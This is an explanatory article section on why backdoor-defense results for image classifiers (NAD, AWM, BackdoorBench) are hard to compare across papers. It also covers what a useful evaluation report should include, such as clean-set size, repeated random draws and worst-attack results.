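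### Why results from different papers are hard to compare

With 1% clean data, NAD's average attack success rate was 35.93% in the original paper and 23.15% in the 2026 tests by Yang, Xu and colleagues. Almost everything about the two experiments was different, so the 13-point drop doesn't show that NAD improved.

| | Li and colleagues (2021) | Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WRN-16-1 | ResNet-18 |
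| Attacks in the average | Six | Nine |
| Dataset | CIFAR-10 for five attacks, GTSRB for one | CIFAR-10 |
| Share of data poisoned | 5% to 10% | 10% by default |
| Clean set | 1% of the training data | 1% of the test data, or about 1% of the training data |
| Average ASR after NAD | 35.93% | 23.15% |
| Average loss of accuracy | 4.7 points | 5.8 points |

The overall averages understate the gap between the two papers because the 2026 tests included newer attacks, which raised the 2026 average. The five CIFAR-10 attacks from the original paper averaged only 11.8% in the 2026 tests, so the two papers are about 24 points apart on similar attacks.

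The 2026 clean set may have been either 100 or 500 CIFAR-10 images, because the paper describes it both as 1% of the test data and as 1% of the training data. The graph of results by set size uses shares of the training data, which fits 500 but does not settle the question. The ambiguity may be greater for ImageNet. The reported percentages suggest that the ImageNet test used 12 classes with 100 test images each. If so, 1% of the test data would be 12 images, or one per class, while 1% of the training data would be roughly 150 if the researchers kept all of the training images in those classes.

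Papers also differ on whether the ASR includes images from the target class. Chai and Chen include them, so the ASR they expect from a clean model depends on the number of classes. It is about 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 2.3% on GTSRB, which has 43 classes. If a trigger works on 1% of images from the other nine CIFAR-10 classes and the model classifies every target-class image correctly, the ASR is 1% without the target class and 10.9% with it. This difference does not explain the gap between the two NAD results, because both papers appear to leave out the target class.

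Results also vary by chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times for each defense they tested. Accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half. Wu and colleagues note that the success of the attack itself also often changes considerably between repetitions, depending on which images the attacker poisons.

### What a useful report would contain

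A report on a defense for small clean sets should give the number of clean images per class and their source. A defender learns much more from "ten images, one per class, from data the model did not train on" than from "0.02% clean data".

An evaluation should also repeat the repair with different random draws of the clean set. A test on 5,000 images measures one repaired model's accuracy to within about a point, but it does not show how accurate the model would have been if repaired with another ten clean images. Two AWM experiments with ten images, apparently with the same settings, differed by 14 points in accuracy. If results typically vary with a standard deviation of ten points, the average of five draws has a margin of error of about 12 points, and reducing that to about five takes 20 draws.

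Researchers should report the result for the worst attack alongside the average, because a defender can't choose which attack to face. Finally, they should fix the settings before testing. For example, they could choose β on two attacks and use the same value for all the others.

BackdoorBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, meets some of these requirements. It includes results for each pair of attack and defense, and anyone can download its backdoored models to test a new defense on them. But its standard protocol gives fine-tuning defenses 5% clean data, far more than a few dozen images. Wei and colleagues also used 5% in their 2025 experiments, but they ran each experiment five times and showed the spread of the results. In their guidelines, Abad and colleagues recommend repeated runs, measures of spread and equal tuning effort for every defense, but they do not mention the size of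 the clean set or repeating the test with a newly drawn one.

Two other evaluations varied the amount of clean data. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* compared 16 defenses using three amounts, in 122,236 experiments. In 2026, Yang, Xu and colleagues used as few as ten clean images, but only for two of their nine standard attacks and on one type of network.
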